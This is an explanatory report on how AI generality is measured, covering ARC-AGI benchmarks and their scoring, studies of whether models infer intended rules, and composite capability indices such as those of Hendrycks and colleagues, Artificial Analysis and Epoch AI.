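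CompressARC, a prize-winning system from 2025, removed most of the other preparation. It trains a random network of only 76,000 parameters on a single puzzle, using no others. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each. The result shows that a system can solve some of the puzzles without having practised on similar ones, but not that CompressARC could learn other things, since its developers designed the network for coloured grids.

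### o3 in December 2024

ARC Prize tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, known as o3-preview, on 100 semi-private puzzles:

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The high-compute run solved about 12 more puzzles than the lower-compute run and cost about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle.

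Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough". In his view, earlier language models stored millions of small programs learned from human text. When prompted, they retrieved one and applied it, which works only if a suitable program is already stored. Chollet thought o3 could combine stored pieces into a new program by searching through possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model judging which looked promising. He acknowledged that this was speculation. His main argument was that GPT-4 could not have reached such scores with any amount of computing power.

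He didn't think o3 was generally intelligent. It failed about 9 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles even at high compute, including some that were easy for people. He also thought its reasoning was less reliable than a computer program, because nothing could run it and check the result directly.

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which are intended for that use, but ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that a capable solver should need little specific training. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, she proposed testing such systems on the same concepts in other domains.

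The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 41 per cent at low effort and 53 per cent at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not trained this version directly on ARC. But it was also a different model, with less computing power for each answer and extra training for chat, so the drop doesn't measure how much training on ARC puzzles had helped.

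Another reason to doubt that the o3-preview result required a new kind of adaptation is that, by December 2024, a large combination of cheap Kaggle entries could reach 81 per cent on the private set, between o3-preview's two scores. The sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that systems built for these puzzles could do about as well. Unlike those systems, o3 could also write code and answer questions about law. A general model had roughly matched specialist systems on a task that general models had done very badly at a year earlier.

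### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but used rules with more steps, which makes brute-force search much harder. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as on ARC-AGI-1. The released version of o3 scored 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at the same setting.

The drop is consistent with o3 having a real but limited ability to combine familiar operations. A drop this large would be surprising if o3 could adapt to anything new, but it doesn't show that o3 was only recalling old puzzles, because a solver may discover short rules without help and still lose track of long ones.

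The best entry in the 2025 Kaggle contest, by the team NVARC, scored 24 per cent on the private set at about 20 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest's computing limit as $50 for 120 puzzles. NVARC combined test-time training with large amounts of artificial practice data.

Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training as one kind of refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution using feedback. In another kind, a model writes a program and runs it on the examples. For the puzzle with the shapes, its first program might keep the largest shape. When that program fails on the second example, the model revises it until it produces the correct output for both.

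By the end of 2025, commercial models scored higher than the Kaggle winner, though they did not have to meet the contest's cost limit. ARC Prize (2025) reports 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq added a refinement loop to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

The loop needs examples with known answers to check each attempt against, which someone planning a new business or negotiating a lease rarely has. Chollet and colleagues also note that the harnesses they had seen were specific to one domain. Poetiq's result therefore shows that Gemini could solve more of the puzzles when a harness organized its work, but not that it could organize such work itself in an unfamiliar domain.

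In 2026 frontier models passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle, compared with 87.5 per cent at $4,560 a puzzle for o3-preview. These prices exclude the cost of training the models, including any practice on similar puzzles, so they don't measure how efficiently the models learned.

### Practice on the puzzle format

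Developers can now generate such practice in many ways. One program generates new grids for all 400 of the original training puzzles. Another uses language models to invent puzzles from descriptions of about 40 per cent of those puzzles, although some of the invented ones are faulty. These generators can make a hidden puzzle's concepts and format familiar, though they can't supply its answer.

Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this familiarity in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. This pairing of numbers with colours is arbitrary, so the model had almost certainly learned it from ARC material.

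Knowing the colours does not give a model the answers and may not help it much. Chollet and colleagues think models are overfitting to the format, whether or not developers intend it, but cannot tell how much this raises scores. They believe the close similarity between the public and private puzzles makes this overfitting possible. They also think the models can adapt to somewhat unfamiliar tasks, but only in areas their training covers well. ARC Prize responded by switching to interactive games for ARC-AGI-3.

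ARC's defenders can reply that every puzzle still has its own rule, which solvers must discover from about three examples. This is a much stricter test than a new school arithmetic problem, where the method is known. Memorized answers would not be enough unless the hidden puzzles had leaked.

But the puzzles share a format, a small set of concepts and a way of checking answers, so ARC is close to a single domain. Developers know what type of task to expect, so ARC has become a fixed task suite with hidden items for a system that has practiced extensively on it. This matches the lower level of Detterman's IQ challenge, where the programmer could see the types of test in advance.

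Under that description, a high score still shows that a system can infer new rules within a known domain, which is more than recall and more than GPT-4 could do. It is not evidence of transfer to a new domain. The test was better evidence of such transfer when the systems being tested had never been trained on similar grids.

### Whether correct answers rest on the intended rule

ConceptARC, a simpler set from 2023, covers 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or above and below. It tests each concept with 30 grids, because a solver who understands a concept should be able to apply it in different settings. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found no robust humanlike abstraction in either version of GPT-4.

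Beger and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom shapes, like the invented one above. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This worked on the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The rule that o3 gave, to delete all the smallest shapes, didn't even fit the examples.

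In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appeared least often and return the one with the second-lowest colour number. This happened to give the right answer on the test grid, but it would fail on some other rows. In the invented rows yellow, red, blue (4, 2, 1) and blue, green, yellow (1, 3, 4), the middle colour also has the second-lowest number. In a third invented row, red, blue, green (2, 1, 3), the middle colour is blue, but Claude's rule would return red.

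When the models received the grids as numbers and could run Python code, o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27 per cent of its correct answers. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. The models' stated rules matched their grids in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, so these rules are probably a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles.

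The comparison with people is less secure because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19 per cent of the human rules, and the people saw pictures instead of numbers. People given numbers might have used numerical shortcuts too, but nobody has tested this. An unintended rule may fit everything the solver was shown, so it is not necessarily a mistake. But a rule that relies on colour numbers will fail if the colours are renumbered, so it is a poor basis for transfer.

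Scores can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule, because it can state the rule correctly and still produce the wrong grid. Given pictures and Python, o3 stated the intended rule in 40 per cent of cases but produced the right grid in 29.2 per cent.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply a rule consistently, using 1,600 newly generated puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. Eight reasoning models with public weights averaged 31 per cent on the new puzzles, against 54 per cent on the originals. Some of the original puzzles may have been in the models' training data, but the new ones may also be harder because, for instance, they show counts as stripes laid over the grid instead of as separate bars.

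The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't apply rules robustly. Some failures could be slips, since a model that inferred every rule correctly but got one grid in ten wrong would complete only 35 per cent of the puzzles. Slips at that rate would not explain why Qwen missed 37 per cent of the grids, so in many cases it probably inferred the wrong rule or only part of the right one.

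In the same study, Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three examples of each puzzle, and it got 17.6 per cent of the test grids right. With 24 examples of each, it got 77.4 per cent, more than any of the language models. The extra examples raised its score but gave it no ability outside the puzzles, which is what Chollet meant when he said that developers can buy skill with data.

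There is also evidence that the models form real abstractions. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen's internal activity was similar for puzzles with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects. This remained true when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. They have not shown that the model uses these representations to find its answers.

### ARC scores and practical work

Dhar and colleagues argue that a higher ARC score does not reliably mean a more useful model. They compared ARC scores with ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and also looked at tests of science questions, extracting information from text, and programming.

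Their evidence consists of graphs without correlation coefficients, so readers can't easily tell how weak the relationship is. The relationship would also look weak on ARC-AGI-2 if most of the models scored close to zero, because small differences between such scores are mostly noise. User votes are an imperfect standard too, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or length.

Still, the general conclusion is plausible, and results from small specialized networks support it. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The released version of o3, at medium effort, scored 53 per cent and 2.9 per cent, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model can't write an email or answer a question about science, so similar ARC scores don't imply similar usefulness.

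This is a problem for anyone who uses ARC to choose an office assistant. To test whether ARC measures an ability to learn, researchers would have to compare ARC scores with how quickly models learn unfamiliar jobs, which Dhar and colleagues did not measure.

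## Definitions and indices of general AI that count abilities, 2018 to 2026

Most published definitions of artificial general intelligence count a system's abilities and leave out how it acquired them. They therefore define general intelligence as breadth, though they differ in what they count.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether to measure "most" by hours or by wages, which can give different answers. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn £20,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn £100,000 each, all working the same hours. A system that outperforms only the clerks covers 60 per cent of the hours but 23 per cent of the wages. The charter also doesn't limit how much a system can be prepared for each task, so a large enough set of specialist programs, with each task routed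 to the right one, could qualify.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. To count as general at any of these levels, a system must reach that level on a wide range of non-physical tasks. These include learning new skills, so something like transfer counts as one kind of task among many. The paper ranks the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI, the level below competent.

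*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes five degrees of generality, from an agent built for a single task to a fully general one. It rates generality separately from autonomy, effectiveness and goal complexity, so an agent can be very general but need constant supervision. OpenAI's definition excludes such an agent.

The European Union's AI Act (2024), which sets duties for companies, describes a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Neither phrase includes a number, so in 2025 the European Commission published an indicative test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes the test but can do only a narrow set of tasks,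 such as transcribing speech, falls outside the definition. The test thus relies mainly on the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for breadth. A company can work out that amount from its own records before anyone has tested the model.

### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, presents their paper as building on *Levels of AGI* by replacing the vague "wide range" of tasks with a list. The list has ten abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, and each is worth 10 per cent of the total:

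| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that learned habits alone don't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
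| Long-term memory storage | Keeping newly learned information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition leaves out physical skills and economically valuable specialized know-how. A system could therefore score 100 per cent without being able to practise law, and automating most jobs would not by itself earn a high score. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

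On-the-spot reasoning is the item closest to fluid intelligence. Its tests cover deduction, induction, planning, inferring other people's states of mind, and working out an unstated rule from feedback. It accounts for 7 of the 30 points that separate the two models, the largest gain on any item. Yet it has no more weight than speed, which is strange if, as some psychologists think, fluid ability is almost the same as general intelligence.

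Both models scored zero for storage, which includes remembering a story after a delay and applying a user's corrections in later sessions. A long prompt can make up for this within one session. But an assistant that spent a week learning to write the staff rota would have to relearn it the next week unless somebody had saved its notes.

Because the total is a sum, losing one ability completely lowers the score by at most 10 points. A system with full marks except for storage would score 90. If it also lacked on-the-spot reasoning, it would score 80, well above GPT-5, although it could neither solve an unfamiliar problem nor retain what someone taught it. A system with full marks for reasoning, working memory and storage, and nothing else, would score only 30, although it might be a better learner than the system scoring 80.

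Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100, so two systems that each scored 90 would not qualify. One might lose its 10 points because it reads slowly and the other because it cannot learn. Readers who treat the total as a measure of how far a system still has to go would miss this difference.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, penalizes gaps more than an ordinary average does. With full marks on the other nine abilities, a storage score of 10 per cent gives a geometric mean of 79 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 91. But a storage score of zero makes the whole result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, despite the progress between them.

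The score also depends on the weights. If reasoning and storage each counted for a quarter and the other eight abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 49. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics each counted double, it would score 66. Weights affect people's scores less, because their scores on different mental tests are correlated.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe what to test rather than supply a fixed dataset, so anyone can write new questions and mark the answers by hand. This protects the score against memorized answers, but the types of task are public, so a high score would still show only breadth over known tasks.

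### The Artificial Analysis index

Indices based on existing tests are easier to keep up to date than a score calculated by hand. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and a "general" category each count for a quarter. The tests are mainly in English and based on text, and the company reports results for visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately.

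For business projects, judges compare two models' work, and the results give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, rather than a percentage. The company subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 0.656, which adds 9.8 points to its index score because the test has a weight of 15 per cent. The choice of 500 and 2,000 therefore affects how much a given lead in business work counts in the index relative to a lead in physics.

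In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index, in which tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60 per cent of the weight. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day. The gap between the leader and the best open-weights model, a type that anyone can download and run, had grown from 3 points to 12. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its developer had not yet released its weights. The best model with released weights scored 32.

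One explanation is that developers of open models had tuned them to public tests, which would inflate their scores for as long as the index relied on such tests. But the company also added, revised and dropped tests at the same time, and the results on individual tests don't fit that explanation well:

| Test | Private | Top score | Best open-weights score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | No | 68% | 37% |
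| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | No | 63% | 34% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research) | Yes | 72% | 45% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | Yes | 46% | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | No | 67% | 67% |

The two widest gaps are on public tests. Terminal-Bench-Science, though public, was new to the index, so developers may have had little time to prepare for it. Still, the company also removed public and saturated questions from its own knowledge test, added new ones and corrected others, and scores fell by only 2 points on average, which suggests that privacy made a limited difference. A better-controlled experiment would give the same models public and private questions of equal difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did for school arithmetic.

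The scores also depend on how much computing a user pays for. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model.

Comparing scores across versions of an index can be misleading. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July 2026, one point more than the leader of version 5. Since version 5, the company had replaced tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions it considered saturated. A rise or fall between versions may therefore result more from changes in the tests than from differences between the models.

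### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI designed its index to compare models over several years, even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index borrows from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) develops the method, which puts the capability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. In simplified form:

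expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer adjusts all three until the formula best fits the known scores. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models rate as more capable if they do well on difficult tests, and tests rate as more difficult if capable models do badly on them.

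Suppose α is 0.1 and a test has a difficulty of 120. Models with capabilities of 150 and 160 should score 95 and 98 per cent, so the test hardly distinguishes them. On a test with a difficulty of 150, they should score 50 and 73 per cent. The easier test is still useful for comparing weaker models, and results from models that took both tests make it possible to place the tests on the same scale.

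Epoch AI's scale has no natural zero or unit, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15 per cent more intelligence than a score of 130. Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. The original GPT-4 scores 126.2, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 162.5. The uncertainty ranges of the last two are roughly 159 to 165 and 159 to 166, so their order is unclear.

A single capability number works well only if models that do better on one test mostly do better on others. A specialist model, for example, might score 27 per cent on the easy test above and 73 per cent on the hard one. The first score corresponds to a capability of 110 and the second to 160, so no single number would reproduce both.

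The method also differs from an average in how it handles a weakness that all models share. If every model scored zero on a test of long-term memory, the formula could only rate the test as extremely hard, and the result would not help rank the models. In Hendrycks and colleagues' total, every model would lose 10 points. An index that ranks models well may therefore give little warning of an ability they all lack.

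### One factor behind many scores

The assumption of a single capability has some support. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The scores were positively correlated, as Spearman had found with schoolboys, and a general factor accounted for much of the correlation. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one component explained roughly 80 per cent of the variation in standard benchmark scores.

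In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors fitted the results better than one. They called these factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on which models and tasks researchers include, as it did in Cattell and Horn's studies of people.

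Thomson's objection to Spearman applies here too, since overlapping skills can produce the same correlations as a general ability. With machines, the correlations could also arise because some models had more training than others. If some schools teach for eight hours a day and others for four, pupils at the eight-hour schools will probably do better in both French and geography. Scores in the two subjects will then correlate across schools even if learning French doesn't help with geography. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, their main component rose steadily with the computing power used in training. This fits the explanation based on amount of training, but it also fits the view that more training produces a more general ability.

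Similar training data could have the same effect as similar amounts of training. Developers train models on much of the same web text, and many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few others, so a sample of hundreds of models may contain far fewer independent cases. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or mainly achievement.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing models that were trained for equal amounts on different subjects. A model's score on the general factor should predict how fast it learns a subject left out of its training if the factor reflects transferable ability, but not if the factor reflects how much of the tested material each model has covered. None of the three studies ran this experiment, so they support using a single number to predict scores on similar tests, but not performance in an unseen domain.

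*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that total scores don't show what a system can do, because they also depend on the benchmark. It discusses methods that estimate properties of the system and of each question, then use both to predict success. An office manager could then estimate how well a system would do a particular job, rather than rely on its average over other jobs.

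### Too strange for a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that minds can be placed in order from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. They argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight the many possible goals and environments, and that for any formula that yields a precise score, another equally plausible formula would yield a very different one.

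Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and that of AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people rarely show. The human mix of abilities is also a poor standard for judging other kinds of intelligence. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, but few people would conclude that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that an AI could surpass people in most respects without first passing through a humanlike stage, so anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning might miss the change.

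A single test therefore proves little about how wide a system's abilities are. A system can get a high IQ score without having wide abilities, or make a bizarre mistake despite having them. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after changes that no person would notice, but people are also fooled by optical illusions. One altered puzzle is thus a poor basis for judging a model. Repeated failure across a whole unfamiliar domain, even after plenty of practice, is stronger evidence against it.

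The argument about weights is strongest when each system leads on at least one test. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode and trails it by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test and gave its 15 per cent weight to the science test, Astra would gain 1.2 points on Opus, more than the published gap of one point. But GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, so no choice of positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Systems can therefore be partially ranked without agreement on a single scale, with an order for some pairs but not all.

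Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition includes both fluid and crystallized intelligence, and they say that weighing one against the other requires arbitrary choices. That is a reason to report breadth and transfer separately.

The practical argument for breadth is that people can check it. A law firm can try a model on fifty old contracts, and it doesn't matter to the firm whether the model learned contract law in training or worked it out during the test. A regulator needs a rule that companies can apply to their own products and that a court can enforce. Proving transfer would require knowing what was in a model's training data, which developers often keep secret.

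This defence works better for some measures than for others. The Commission's threshold is easy to apply because it counts calculations, but training a narrow model can also take 10²³ calculations, so the Commission needed an exception for such models. Anyone willing to run the tests by hand can calculate Hendrycks and colleagues' score. Private tests make an index harder to game, but users then have to trust the organization that holds the questions. When a firm takes on work that none of the tests cover, even an accurate index can't replace a trial on that work.

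## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: unfamiliar games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, a model has to work out what it is supposed to do, whereas in most of the tests behind the composite indices it knows from the start. Human designers made the test's 135 small games by hand. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

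Even the games' names are meaningless codes, such as cd82, to avoid giving hints. In cd82, the player must turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture in the top left corner. A newcomer sees only coloured shapes, and might begin by pressing a key and noticing that one shape turns.

The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how the designers tried to keep anything a player could already know out of the games. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. As a rough check, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of the games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. This is one practical way to decide whether two tasks belong to the same domain.

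ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for its contest. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less than it did with the earlier ARC puzzles.

### Human players and the scoring rule

About ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that humans score 100 per cent means only that every game met this standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each of the public games, which are the easier ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

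The score depends on actions as well as success. An action is an input that affects the state of the game, such as a key press. Thinking and using tools don't count, so a model can deliberate over a move at no cost to its score. For each level that it completes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

In the examples that ARC Prize gives, a person needs 10 actions for a level. An AI that also takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. (In official runs ARC Prize stops the model after five times the human number, so a completed level really scores at least 4 per cent.)

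At launch, the human baseline for each level came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 1. ARC Prize changed both rules on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline is now the median among people who completed the level, and the cap is 1.15. ARC Prize had found a level where one unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. The old cap also meant that a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100 per cent, even by beating it on every other level.

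Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15, and the total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent. An AI that finishes the game but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25 per cent.

*momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to get the result it wanted. The complaint is fair about the headline comparison, because the 100 per cent for humans measures whether anyone can finish a game, while the figure for AI measures efficiency. But the rule can't explain most of the gap at launch. A model that finished every level within the action limit would score at least 4 per cent, and one that scores below 1 per cent can have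 completed little beyond some of the first levels.

### From March to July

These are scores on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's own harness, before GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable class | about 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |

*ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* in The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in March with 0.37 per cent under the original rule. Claude Opus 4.6 moved ahead after the rule change, but differences this small mean little. In a 2025 preview contest, a much simpler system scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried as many of them as it could. Its score mostly shows how far informed trial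 and error could get on those games.

Opus 4.6 did far better on some games with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, which let the model write Python code to search a game's history. The researchers developed the harness using three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the whole public set. In a version of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it, so the model could evidently read the grid and work the controls. In BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

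ARC Prize took this as clear evidence that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, and The Decoder described TR87 as a known environment. But TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness did carry over to at least one new game. BP35 may simply be harder, since only 2 of 14 people finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs to find out why the models failed. Most often, they identified an action's effect but not its purpose in the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it didn't combine the two actions to copy the target.

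The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted actions testing ideas from Breakout. A system that could only look for the nearest familiar example would behave this way.

Even a success could mislead them. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, and Opus kept clicking. (Coding agents did the first pass of this analysis before a person checked it, and GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a different set-up than its official score.)

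GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto considers this scandalously good compared with other models but scandalously bad compared with people. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent and finished five public games that no model had finished before. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning and reported that Opus 5 had translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

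The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests another explanation. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though nobody has shown that it did. Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor in Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, which gives this explanation some support. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

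### What a model remembers between moves

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That is about 42 screens, at one character for each of a screen's 4,096 cells, and some levels take people 50 actions.

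OpenAI reran the public games with two settings used in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarizes old parts of the history instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on the harder semi-private ones, so these scores don't support The Decoder's headline that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5. If GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score rose in the same proportion as its public score, it would reach about 22 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent under the same rule, which is a more useful standard than 100 per cent.

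There is a strong case for these settings when comparing models with people. ARC Prize says that humans and AI received identical information, but human testers could remember what they had just been thinking. The error analysis may also need rechecking, because a model that has lost its reasons for trying something can easily appear not to have learned from it.

ARC Prize originally held that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help with new tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, co-founder Chollet then ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use and that the company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that the comparison may not be equal if companies use different settings, but he thought that acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings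 and costs.

Who deserves credit for a score depends on what the software around the model supplies:

| Set-up | What carries over from one move to the next | What a high score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's Standard harness | Notes that the model chooses to write down | The model, including its skill at taking notes |
| Provider Adapter harness | Hidden reasoning, plus summaries of older play | The model and a general-purpose memory |
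| Duke's harness | A history that the model can search with code | The model, its tools and the developers' choices |
| A program that replays human games | Complete solutions | The people who played |

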